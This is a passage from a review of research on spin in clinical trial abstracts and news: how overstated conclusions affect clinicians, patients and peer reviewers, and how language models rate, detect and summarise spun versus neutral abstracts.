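In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) used data from the Japanese trial to examine whether readers with research experience resist spin better. They counted a rating as proper if a doctor scored an overstated conclusion below 5 for validity, or a neutral one 5 or above.

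Among doctors who read overstated conclusions, those who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of a proper rating (odds ratio 2.97, interval 1.65 to 5.34). But they also rated the neutral conclusions more harshly, as the raw counts show:

| | Gave an overstated conclusion less than 5 | Gave a neutral conclusion less than 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had led research | 71 of 106 (67%) | 47 of 94 (50%) | 17 points |
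| Had not led research | 88 of 180 (49%) | 75 of 187 (40%) | 9 points |

Much of the researchers' apparent skill therefore came from being stricter about both kinds of conclusion. The gap in the last column measures how well each group told the two kinds apart. The researchers' gap is wider, at 17 compared with 9, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

If a test of AI evaluators contains only spun abstracts, a model that gives every paper a low score will seem to resist spin. Including neutral abstracts of the same trials shows whether the model can distinguish spun abstracts from neutral ones, and including abstracts of trials with clearly positive results would show whether it can recognise good evidence.

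Doctors' odds of properly rating an overstated conclusion fell by about a third with each additional ten years in practice (odds ratio 0.67, interval 0.49 to 0.91), while their ratings of neutral conclusions hardly changed. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest this is because younger doctors had more training in appraising evidence, which became compulsory for Japanese medical students in the 2000s. However, the experiment did not randomise time in practice, and the analysis was exploratory.

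### Significance and spin together

All these experiments used trials in which at least one primary outcome was not statistically significant. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, varied significance as well as spin. They invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. Two abstracts reported a confidence interval from 0.08 to 2.54 with p = 0.04, and two reported −0.08 to 2.70 with p = 0.06. One abstract in each pair had spin in the title, the results and the conclusion.

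The 297 people who completed the study, 81% of them students, rated their agreement with the statement "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The table shows the median answers.

| | Neutral | Spun |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 | 7 | 7 |

When p was 0.06, spin moved the median rating from complete disagreement almost to complete agreement. When p was 0.04, the median rating was already at the top of the scale without spin, so the experiment can't show whether spin would have raised it further.

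The neutral column shows a problem unrelated to spin. The two abstracts contain almost the same evidence, yet the median answer moved from one end of the scale to the other as the p-value crossed 0.05. An answer of 1 is not sensible for the abstract with p = 0.06, because the estimate favours Naranex and nearly all of the interval is on its side of zero. A careful reader would lean towards agreement or stay near the middle, and would separately ask whether 1.31 points matter to a patient. At least three-quarters of the readers of the neutral abstract chose 1, apparently because they took "no statistically significant difference" to mean no difference.

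The five-point gap between readers of the spun and neutral abstracts therefore combines two errors. Spin made readers too confident in the drug, and the neutral wording made them too dismissive of it. A spin effect measures only how far apart the two groups are, not which group is closer to the evidence.

Spin was unusually heavy in this experiment. The spun abstracts described some differences as "much better" and reported favourable subgroup results that the neutral ones left out. They also presented non-severe side effects as less common with Naranex, based on 5 cases in 63 patients against 6 in 57 (p = 0.89). Jankowski and colleagues note that they can't tell which of these elements influenced readers, or whether all of them were needed. The experiment used only one invented trial, and 26% of randomised participants did not complete the experiment.

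### Patients reading health news

Spin in news stories produced the largest effects on a 0 to 10 scale. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and caregivers. Most were women over 50, and more than half said they relied on health news for decisions about their own health. Each read one story about a drug, with or without spin, and rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

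For stories about laboratory and animal studies, the average was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without, a difference of 1.7. The difference was 1.8 for early trials without randomisation (7.6 against 5.8) and 2.3 for later randomised trials (7.2 against 4.9). Given the reported standard deviations, the standardised effects are about 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, roughly three times SPIIN's.

To make the neutral stories, the researchers removed the spin from the originals and also added cautions to every one. The standard caution for laboratory and animal research explained that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for use in patients. That is strong evidence on the question readers had to answer, so part of the difference in their answers reflects the caution rather than the removal of spin. The researchers also looked for heavily spun originals, choosing the story with the most spin when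 several outlets had spun the same study.

Readers of the neutral stories about animal and laboratory research were closer to the evidence than readers of the stories with spin, but they remained optimistic despite the warnings, giving the drugs 5.8 out of 10. The scale runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and doesn't ask for a percentage, but an answer above the midpoint is hard to reconcile with an approval rate below 1%.

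### Why the results differ

Four of these reports used a similar 0 to 10 question about the treatment, so their results can be compared. Positive numbers mean spin made the treatment look better.

| Experiment | Readers | What differed between versions | Spin effect (95% interval) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIIN | 300 cancer clinicians | The whole abstract | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) | 0.25 |
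| *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* | 190 clinicians and researchers | The whole abstract | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.07) | About 0.3 |
| Shinohara and colleagues | 567 primary care doctors | The conclusion only | −0.07 (−0.42 to 0.28) | −0.03 |
| Boutron and colleagues, animal and laboratory studies | 300 patients and caregivers | The whole story, plus cautions | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) | About 0.7 |
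| Same report, early trials | 300 patients and caregivers | The whole story, plus cautions | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) | About 0.7 |
| Same report, randomised trials | 300 patients and caregivers | The whole story, plus cautions | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) | About 0.9 |

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the gap between patients and professionals, and the first that Boutron and colleagues mention, but it doesn't explain the differences among the professionals. Spin swayed the clinicians in SPIIN, who had experience of running trials, but not the Japanese doctors, most of whom had never led a study. Shinohara and colleagues found no sign that overstatement raised the perceived benefit even among the doctors without that experience.

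Differences in what other information readers had fit the results better. The Japanese doctors always had the primary outcome and its result. Some readers of the spun SPIIN abstracts did not, and news stories usually give far fewer numbers than abstracts do. A claim seems to have less influence when the text contains the figures needed to check it. The average effect in the two experiments with fully rewritten abstracts is about 0.67 points higher than in Shinohara and colleagues' experiment, a larger gap than chance would easily produce.

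The strength of the spin could explain the same pattern, though, because the spin was mildest in the Japanese trial and heavier in the news stories and the invented back pain trial. Jankowski and colleagues also found a very large effect even though every version reported the primary result and its p-value, so visible numbers do not always protect readers. Their readers were mostly students, and the spun abstract surrounded the main result with favourable subgroup findings. None of these experiments varied the conclusion and the visibility of the primary result independently, using the same abstracts and similar readers, which could have separated the two explanations.

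### From ratings to decisions

None of these experiments measured effects on patients' treatment. A clinician who rates a drug 3.6 instead of 2.9 may not prescribe it more often, because guidelines, colleagues, cost and the patient's wishes also affect the choice. Chiu and colleagues found only one study of actual decisions, a retrospective comparison of published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. Three of the 16 trials without positive results had been published with spin, and the agency had judged those trials questionable or negative. But the agency's reviewers assess data that companies submit, so this is weak evidence of how spin affects a doctor who has only the article.

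Participants in these experiments also saw only the abstract, not the full paper. In SPIIN, spin made clinicians more interested in reading the full paper, which could have led some of them to correct their first impression. In the Japanese trial, interest was almost the same with and without overstatement. Some participants in the back pain experiment said they would need the full report before choosing between the drugs. Testing with an abstract alone is still realistic for a busy reader and for an AI evaluator that searches a database of abstracts, but it is less realistic for an AI reviewer that receives the whole manuscript.

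The readers were volunteers, and usually a small fraction of those invited. Only 11% of the Japanese doctors who received an invitation visited the study's website. The preprint of *The Impact of Spin on the Interpretations of Abstracts* reports 6,794 invitations for 190 eligible responses, and the news trials needed 80,763 emails to recruit 900 participants. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the two groups fair, but people who choose to rate abstracts may read them more carefully than their colleagues do, so spin could have a larger effect on typical readers.

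It is also hard to tell which human readers spin has misled. Someone who has read one version of an abstract can't judge the other afresh, so each person saw only one, and the investigators had to detect a shift of less than a point among ratings that varied by nearly three points. A language model can read both versions in separate sessions with no memory of the first, so a researcher can measure the effect of spin on each model for each pair of abstracts and see which abstracts cause it.

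## What peer reviewers catch, miss and ask for

Unlike the clinicians in these experiments, who saw only an abstract, peer reviewers get the whole manuscript and can ask for changes before publication. Surveys still find spin in many published abstracts, so reviewers don't remove all of it. To measure how much they remove, researchers need the submitted manuscript, the reviewers' reports and the published article, but most journals keep the first two private. The BioMed Central medical journals publish all three, and much of the evidence comes from them.

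### Manuscripts before and after review

In a second paper, published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2016, Lazarus and colleagues compared the submitted and published versions of the 128 non-randomised studies whose abstracts they had classified. They also read the peer reviewers' comments.

Reviewers identified at least one example of spin in 70 of the manuscripts (55%). They pointed out 123 examples in all, and the authors completely deleted 82 of them (67%). But in 97 reports (76%), the reviewers failed to identify spin in the abstract's conclusion. In 19 reports (15%), they asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 of those the authors did.

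Later papers have cited these figures less exactly. Khan, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, give the first as "nearly 80%" and write that 15% of reviewers asked for spin in the abstract's conclusion. The 15% is a share of articles, not reviewers, and covers requests about any part of the manuscript.

The 76% makes the reviewers look better than they were, because it is a share of all 128 reports, including those with no spin in the abstract's conclusion. A lecture by one of the study's co-authors, Boutron (2024), in *Distorsion des résultats de la recherche clinique*, gives the missing counts:

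| Spin in the abstract's conclusion | Submitted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66 | 61 |
| Moderate | 24 | 24 |
| Low | 10 | 17 |
| None | 28 | 26 |

Before review, 100 of the conclusions contained spin. If the 97 failures were all among these, reviewers missed spin in nearly every conclusion that had any. After review, 102 conclusions contained spin, though five fewer had a high level of it. Even a conclusion with low spin still makes the unsupported claim. These totals don't show how many individual abstracts improved or got worse.

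Reviewers of randomised trials had a similarly mixed effect. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) examined 93 trial reports from the same family of journals. After reviewers' comments, authors toned down the conclusions of 27 reports and inflated those of 3. In 15 reports, they added unplanned analyses without labelling them as such in the published article. Every extra analysis is another chance to find a difference by luck, even though a reviewer's request for one can look rigorous.

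Corrections did not always reach the abstract either. Authors changed the trial's conclusions in 30 of the 93 reports but the abstract's conclusion in only 15. An AI evaluator that searches a database of abstracts may therefore read a claim that the authors have already softened in the full article.

Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare the discussion sections of 446 trial reports before and after review. The average number of sentences acknowledging a limitation rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that had acknowledged no limitations, 63 acknowledged at least one when published. The average score for hedging (the use of words such as "may" and "suggest") rose only from 7.07 to 7.30, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

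In the two manuscripts that Keserlioglu and colleagues examined closely, authors had been under pressure to tone down some statements and make others less speculative. The software scored every sentence in the discussion and none in the abstract, so a few important corrections to a conclusion would barely change the average score. With that reservation, peer review seems better at adding caveats around a claim than at changing the claim.

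Main conclusions rarely change between the preprint, which authors post online before peer review, and the journal article. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials with both versions. The outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed in 65 of them, but the main conclusion changed in only 2. This is weak evidence that reviewers fail to correct spin, because many of the original conclusions may have been right.

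All these comparisons leave out manuscripts that were never published in a journal. If reviewers tend to reject heavily spun papers, review reduces spin by more than the comparisons suggest. *Pandemic scientific data sharing recommendations* cites a study of trial preprints that gives some sign of this. Preprints still unpublished a year later had more spin than those published in journals. Reviewers may have rejected the spun ones, or their authors may have given up on them for other reasons.

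### A funder whose editors look for spin

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, runs its own peer review and must publish a final report on every project it pays for. In *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied 64 of these reports, all from projects that had also produced at least one journal article.

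PCORI's reviewers or editors identified spin in 55 of the 64 reports (86%). Many of their comments were about authors emphasising statistically significant results over the outcomes and analyses they had planned. Authors responded adequately in 47 of the 55 cases. In 38 they changed the text, and in 9 they gave a scientific reason for not changing it, which the editors accepted. PCORI accepted the other 8 reports without a full response.

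PCORI's process differs from a journal's in ways that could affect spin. Its editors work from written methodology standards and are trained to look for problems including spin. The reviewers usually include subject experts, a methodologist and a patient representative. An associate editor sends the report back until it meets the minimum standard, which took two or more revisions for 44 of the 64 reports. Authors must report every outcome in the approved protocol and have up to 15,000 words to do it, so they have little excuse for leaving out a disappointing result.

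Authors also have no need to make the project look exciting, because PCORI can't reject a report the way a journal can turn down a sound study whose results aren't novel. Some pressure remains, since authors may want the results to support their next grant application.

The difference between PCORI's 86% and the journals' 55% does not show better detection, because the PCORI reports were longer and may have contained more spin to begin with. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues coded the reviewers' comments but did not search the reports for spin themselves, so nobody knows how much the reviewers missed. The study also had no comparison group that could separate the effect of the standards from that of the trained editors or the guaranteed publication.

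The coding of authors' responses was also fairly generous. One reviewer wanted the abstract to mention confounding, the possibility that some other difference between the groups explained the result. The authors added the warning only to the discussion, but the raters counted the comment as addressed. The study's first author, who rated some of the reports, was also a PCORI associate editor. Even this peer review process sometimes encouraged spin. In one case, an associate editor urged authors to focus on p-values and interpret their results more positively, though they changed little in response.

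The corrections did not reliably carry over to the journal articles about the same projects. PCORI's comments about spin were relevant to 44 articles, and 27 of these (61%) contained the same spin. The rate was 12 of 19 (63%) among articles that journals accepted before PCORI sent its comments, and 14 of 24 (58%) among those accepted afterwards. Because the groups are small, the 95% interval for this five-point difference runs from a rate roughly 34 points lower after the comments to one 25 points higher, so the comments could have helped considerably or not at all. Researchers had probably submitted some of the later articles before the comments arrived.

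Different accounts of one study can contain different amounts of spin. Of the 20 articles that journals accepted after the feedback and whose authors had dealt with all the comments on their PCORI report, 11 had the same spin as the report's first draft. An evaluator that reads only the journal article would miss the correction made in the report. These findings don't isolate the effect of asking authors to remove spin. A randomised trial of such an editorial request, covered later, tests that more directly.

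### The same methods with a different result

Reviewers may also judge a study more leniently when its result is positive. Emerson and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2010, using a fabricated manuscript about antibiotics to prevent infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. In the invented trial, all patients received a dose before surgery and half continued treatment for 24 hours afterwards. The manuscript had two versions, identical except that one reported an advantage for one of the treatments and the other reported no difference.

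Both versions also contained the same five deliberate errors. The team chose a question on which either answer would matter to doctors, according to *Journal bias*, a Science News report on the study from when one of its investigators presented it in 2009. The reviewers, volunteers for two orthopaedic journals, knew they might receive a test manuscript that year, but nothing identified it as a test when it arrived. The investigators randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the versions, and 210 returned a review.

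| | Positive version | No-difference version | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% | < .001 |
| Average number of errors found, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 | < .001 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 | .005 |

A reviewer could defend the first difference by arguing that readers are more interested in a treatment that works, but that argument doesn't apply to the methods, which were the same word for word, or to the errors. Reviewers of the no-difference version found about twice as many errors, probably because they read more critically, but they still missed more than four out of five.

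The preference was clearer at the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where Science News gives recommendation rates of 98% against 71%. For *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* it gives 97% against 90%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment used one manuscript in one specialty, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

Evidence from real submissions is less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* found that manuscripts with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as those with negative results, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.88. After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict Emerson and colleagues. Their recommendation rates of 97.3% and 80.0% give a ratio of 1.22, which is well inside the first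 interval, although recommending a manuscript is not the same as publishing it.

Emerson and colleagues' two versions reported different data, so their experiment did not test spin, and its result may not apply to a spun account of a nonsignificant result. In SPIIN, clinicians who read spun abstracts rated the trials as less rigorous, whereas Emerson's reviewers scored the methods higher when the result was positive. The experiment does establish a motive for spin. If reviewers recommend positive papers more often and check them less closely, authors gain by making an inconclusive result look positive, at least when the reviewers don't notice.

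### Human reviews as a yardstick for AI

Developers use human reviews and acceptance decisions to train and evaluate AI reviewers. A model that agrees with these human judgments can predict which papers reviewers like, but it may also miss the spin that reviewers miss.

The figures from Lazarus and colleagues show that such a test could favour a model that never reports spin over one that identifies it perfectly. Suppose a developer labels an abstract's conclusion as free of spin whenever the reviewers did not object to it. If the 97 failures were among the 100 spun conclusions, the developer would label 125 of the 128 conclusions as free of spin. A model that never reported spin would agree with 98% of the labels. A model that identified all 100 spun conclusions and raised no false alarms would agree with only 31 of the 128, or 24%.

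Using more reviewers for each paper would not solve this. Averaging evens out differences between strict and lenient reviewers, but it keeps any error that most of them make, such as a preference for positive results. Reviewers also share other errors that have nothing to do with a study's quality. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes an experiment at an orthopaedic journal in which 119 reviewers assessed one manuscript. Of those who could see the names of its prestigious authors, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who could not. Reviewers who saw the names also scored the methods higher, though they found a similar number of the errors planted in the manuscript.

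Language can have a similar effect. Science News reports an older experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received the same paper either in English or in their own language. They overwhelmingly rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the errors in it. Training a model to predict scores like these would reward it for learning the reviewers' preferences along with their judgement. However, these experiments all involved medical reviewers, and many AI reviewers learn from reviews at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers may share different preferences.

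Acceptance decisions also cover only the papers that authors submit. *The role of results in deciding to publish* (Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2023) found in a survey that authors were more likely to write up and submit significant results than nonsignificant ones. A model trained on those decisions would have relatively few of the plainly reported nonsignificant results it needs to compare with spun ones.

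Reviewers' comments are more useful than their verdicts, provided developers don't treat a lack of comment as approval. When a reviewer objects to a particular sentence and the authors delete it, the sentence was probably spun, so the 82 deletions in the sample from Lazarus and colleagues are reasonable training examples for a model. Requests for changes need more care because reviewers sometimes ask authors to add spin.

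To test whether a model resists spin, a researcher needs correct answers that don't depend on what reviewers noticed. The design Emerson and colleagues used provides them, because the researcher knows where the five errors are and that the methods are identical. A model that finds fewer errors in the positive version, or scores its methods higher, is wrong no matter how many human reviewers agree with it. Pairs of spun and neutral texts can test the effect of wording in the same way, provided both versions report the same facts.

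## Language models reading spun trial abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the same 60 abstracts that clinicians rated in SPIIN, which come in spun and neutral pairs. Researchers can therefore compare the models' ratings directly with the clinicians'. The models ranged from open models with 7 billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had to decide whether an abstract contained spin, answer the same five questions as the clinicians, and summarise the abstract in plain language.

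### Detecting spin

The prompt for the first task defined spin, gave two examples (stressing a secondary outcome or a subgroup) and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the abstract contained spin. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 97% (58 of the 60 abstracts), followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Models that scored close to 50% gave the same answer for every abstract.

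A model may be able to score well on these pairs without comparing the conclusion with the results. Yun and colleagues print the conclusions of two neutral versions, and both contain the phrase "not more effective than". If most of the other neutral versions use it too, a model could do well by looking for that phrase.

### Rating the benefit

For the second task, the models rated each abstract from 0 to 10 on the SPIIN questions, one question at a time. The prompt did not mention spin. Yun and colleagues then fitted a regression for each model:

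score = β₀ + β₁ × spin

Spin is 1 for a spun abstract and 0 for a neutral one. Because spin is the only predictor, β₀ is the mean score for the neutral versions and β₁ is the spin effect. The regression does not account for the pairing, although both versions in a pair describe the same trial. Comparing scores within pairs would give the same estimate, usually with a narrower confidence interval.

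On the question about benefit to patients, the spin effect averaged 3.38 points across the 22 models, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. Among the models, it ranged from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. The models' spin effects on rigour and importance were smaller, but generally still higher than the clinicians', which were negative.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant, as six families with models of different sizes show:

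| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.20 (8B) | 4.40 (70B) |
| Med42 | 2.97 (8B) | 4.83 (70B) |
| OpenBioLLM | 2.74 (8B) | 4.40 (70B) |
| OLMo 2 | 3.23 (7B) | 6.00 (13B) |
| Llama 2 | 3.50 (7B) | 2.69 (70B) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.07 (8B) | 2.50 (standard) |

The spin effect was larger for the bigger model in four of the six families. These four results are not all independent, because Med42 and OpenBioLLM are medical adaptations of Llama 3.

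### Recognising spin without allowing for it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled spin correctly in nearly every abstract, yet it rated treatments 2.50 points more beneficial when the abstract had spin. GPT-4o Mini, the second-best detector, had a spin effect of 3.57, above the average. Six models detected spin with more than 80% accuracy, and all six had a larger spin effect on rated benefit than the clinicians did. A model can therefore identify spin when asked about it and still rate a treatment as much more beneficial when the abstract is spun.

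The difference between the prompts may explain this. The detection prompt defined spin and described what to look for. The benefit prompt did neither and restricted the output to a score, so the model could not work through the results in writing first. When Yun and colleagues had the models check for spin before rating, a remedy covered later, the spin effect fell. This suggests that the models could detect spin but did not use that ability when asked only to rate benefit.

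Writing out the problem does not always help, though. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 cases with a flaw in the causal reasoning, such as confounding. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that did not account for it. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest detection rate, 91.2%, and still did this in 49.5% of cases. The cases were causal puzzles rather than trial abstracts, but the results suggest that an evaluator may warn about spin in writing without adjusting its score for it.

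Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for a similar gap inside the models. He trained a simple classifier to predict the strength of evidence for a medical claim from the internal activations of 22 open models. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier averaged about 72. When the models were asked to state the grade, they did no better than chance. However, the classifier's signal came largely from the words in the claims and did not carry over to other topics or grading systems. The claims were also single sentences, mostly without the data needed to grade them. The classifier may have learned how people phrase well-supported and poorly supported claims, so this is only weak evidence that the models had assessed the evidence correctly and failed to report it.

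### Plain-language summaries

In the third task, the models had to write a summary of each abstract that a fifth grader could understand. Yun and colleagues then had three of the models answer the SPIIN questions again, using the summaries. The table compares how much spin affected rated benefit for the original abstracts and for the summaries.

| Model giving the ratings | Original abstracts | Summaries |
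|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

Summarising left the spin effect almost unchanged. The size of the effect depended much more on which model gave the ratings than on which model wrote the summary, so the 22 models seem to have passed on spin to a similar degree.

In one example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun and a neutral abstract for a trial of a drug for children with a form of leukaemia. From the spun abstract, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", but also that girls on the treatment did better than boys and that the treatment was "a good thing for survival". This summary kept both the disappointing main result and the favourable findings around it, and it contradicts itself. From the neutral abstract, the model wrote that the treatment wasn't better than the regular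 medicine.

Language models can make the opposite error with neutral abstracts, treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. One trial tested whether information before chemotherapy reduced patients' distress. From the neutral version of the abstract, Llama 3 8B concluded that the information "didn't really help them feel better". The nonsignificant result left that question open, but a reader of the summary would have no way to know this.

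No people rated the summaries, so the experiment does not show how much they would mislead a patient. The three models that rated them were also susceptible to spin. A careful human reader might notice the contradiction in the leukaemia summary and discount its praise.

### Abstracts from other specialties

Because thirty pairs from one field of medicine is a small sample, Yun and colleagues collected 150 more abstracts of randomised trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. Human coders had found spin in all 150. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, following the instructions that SPIIN's researchers had used.

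The average spin effect on benefit was 1.99 points, well below the 3.38 for the cancer pairs but still substantial. Accuracy at detecting spin fell to 60%, though the best model, GPT-4o Mini, reached 77%. Spin again carried over into the summaries, with effects between 0.80 and 1.70 points depending on which model gave the ratings.

Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to having a model write the neutral versions. GPT-4o may have left some spin in place, which would also make the two versions harder to tell apart. Alternatively, the effect may be smaller because GPT-4o apparently worked from the abstract alone and could not add missing results from the full article, as SPIIN's researchers had done. In that case, the two versions would differ less in content, and 1.99 would be a better estimate of the effect of wording. The trials and their spin also differed, and the data can't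 separate these explanations. No clinicians rated the 150 pairs, so they can't be used to compare models with people.

### Are models more susceptible than people?

Yun and colleagues conclude that language models are more susceptible to spin than human experts. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since 21 of the 22 models had a spin effect above 1.35 points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for clinicians. The exception, BioMedGPT 7B, sometimes failed to give a valid score.

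A larger spin effect is not necessarily a larger error, because the two versions of an abstract often contain different facts. One SPIIN pair describes a trial of an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. In the excerpt of the spun version that Yun and colleagues print, the main figures come from women with mildly abnormal test results. The combined examination found more precancerous changes in this group, 14.4% against 11.4%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.035 (the more usual two-sided value would be about 0.07). The neutral version gives the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9% with p = 0.143, and states that the addition was not more effective. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the spun version and 3 from the neutral one.

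Part of that four-point difference reflects correct reading. Someone who knows only that the addition helped one group has more reason for optimism than someone who also knows the overall result. A perfect reader would therefore show a spin effect above zero on many of these pairs, and nobody has worked out how large it should be.

The clinicians read the same pairs, so the differences in content don't explain why the models' ratings moved almost five times as far as theirs. But given those differences, some clinicians may have reacted too little. A busy reader who misses the words "not more effective" will rate both versions alike and seem to resist spin, as would a model that ignores the text.

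It would help to know the models' average score for each version as well as the difference. In the colposcopy example, GPT-4o Mini's 3 for the neutral version is close to the clinicians' average of 2.9 for neutral abstracts, but its 7 for the spun version is hard to justify from a subgroup result. Its error there is mostly that it scores the spun version too high. Another model could show the same difference because it scores neutral versions too low, treating "not more effective" as proof that the drug does nothing.

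Models and clinicians may also use the scale differently. One way to allow for this is to include trials that clearly succeeded and express the spin effect as a share of the distance between failure and success:

relative spin effect = (spun − neutral) / (clearly positive − neutral)

If clinicians gave successful treatments an average of 5, spin would have moved their ratings about a third of the way from their average for the neutral versions to their average for successful treatments (0.71 / 2.1). If a model gave 2 to the neutral versions and 9 to successful treatments, a spin effect of 3.38 would be about half of the way (3.38 / 7). With these invented figures, the model would still be more susceptible than the clinicians, but by a factor of about 1.4 instead of nearly five. The real ratings for successful treatments are unknown because every trial in the SPIIN set had a nonsignificant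 primary outcome.

The human benchmark also depends on which people are tested. Patients and caregivers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* shifted by 1.7 to 2.3 points, about as much as the less susceptible models. Those readers had different texts, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are a reason to limit the conclusion to experienced clinicians. The evidence supports the claim that the models tested responded more than cancer clinicians did to the differences between these versions, and that at least some of the extra response was probably error.

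### Memory and newer models

The training data for any of the 22 models could have included the test abstracts. Journals published the spun versions years ago, and the neutral ones have been public since 2014 as a supplement to the SPIIN paper. Prior exposure could raise a model's detection score even if the model had no skill at recognising spin. The effect on benefit ratings is harder to predict, since a model that had memorised a trial's real result might rate both versions alike. Masking the drug names and leaving out the titles makes recall harder, but the numbers in an abstract could still identify it.

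Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, tested how much models rely on memory of trials. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 classified 250 cancer trials by whether they had met their primary outcome. Given only the article's DOI, a code that identifies a publication, the models were right for 63% to 67% of the trials, compared with 58% for always answering "yes". Some of this small advantage may come from the journal and year, which a DOI can reveal, rather than from memory of the trial.

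Windisch then altered the abstracts so that each trial had the opposite result. The models followed the altered text 96% to 99% of the time, and adding the real DOI made little difference. Memory therefore seems to have little influence on a model's answer when the text states a clear result. Windisch changed the results and the conclusion together in every abstract, so they agreed, whereas in many spun abstracts they conflict. The experiment therefore did not test spin. Changing only the conclusion would show which of the two a model follows.

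The models in Yun and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with only a number. Many current models reason at length before they answer, which might lead them to check the primary outcome. Windisch's study used newer models but did not ask them to rate benefit, so it cannot show whether the spin effect has shrunk. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found a related weakness: the phrasing of a patient's question shifted models' answers about a treatment even when the evidence supplied was the same. That is a reason not to assume the spin effect has gone away. Repeating the benefit ratings with current models would take few resources and would test this better than extrapolating from either study.

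### Ten trials that looked successful

The 250 trials came from an earlier study by the same group. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used the errors of language models to find misleading conclusions. The group sampled two-arm cancer trials with one primary outcome, published between 2005 and 2023 in seven leading journals. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each trial had met its primary outcome, and agreed on 243 of the 250 before discussion. Their final classification was 146 positive trials and 104 negative.

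Three OpenAI models then made the same judgement from different parts of the abstract. The table shows how often each was right.

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusion | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusion | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

Koechli and colleagues reasoned that if a model classifies a failed trial as positive from the abstract's conclusion but as negative from the whole abstract, the conclusion probably misrepresents the result. The most accurate model, o1, classified ten trials this way.

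Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. They came from trials that included volasertib for ovarian cancer, trabectedin for two kinds of sarcoma, and bevacizumab added to chemotherapy for bowel cancer. The conclusion of a melanoma trial reported an improvement in the primary outcome, but only in a subgroup. Another, from a trial of stem-cell transplants for myeloma, mentioned the primary outcome, which had not improved, alongside secondary outcomes that had, without identifying which was which.

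The other two conclusions were not spun. One trial compared total body irradiation with chemotherapy before a transplant in children with leukaemia, and the other compared two drugs for cancer that had spread to the bone. Both conclusions correctly named the better treatment, which was the established one. But they didn't make clear which treatment was new, and o1 apparently treated the better one as new. The wording could be clearer, but a doctor would still know which treatment had worked better.

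For comparison, Koechli and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen negative trials that o1 had classified correctly. Seven of the conclusions stated that the trial had failed or reported only the negative primary result, and two reported the primary outcome together with other findings. Only one left out the overall primary result and reported a positive subgroup instead. One researcher classified the conclusions in both groups, knowing which ones had misled the model, so a blinded count might show a smaller difference between the groups.

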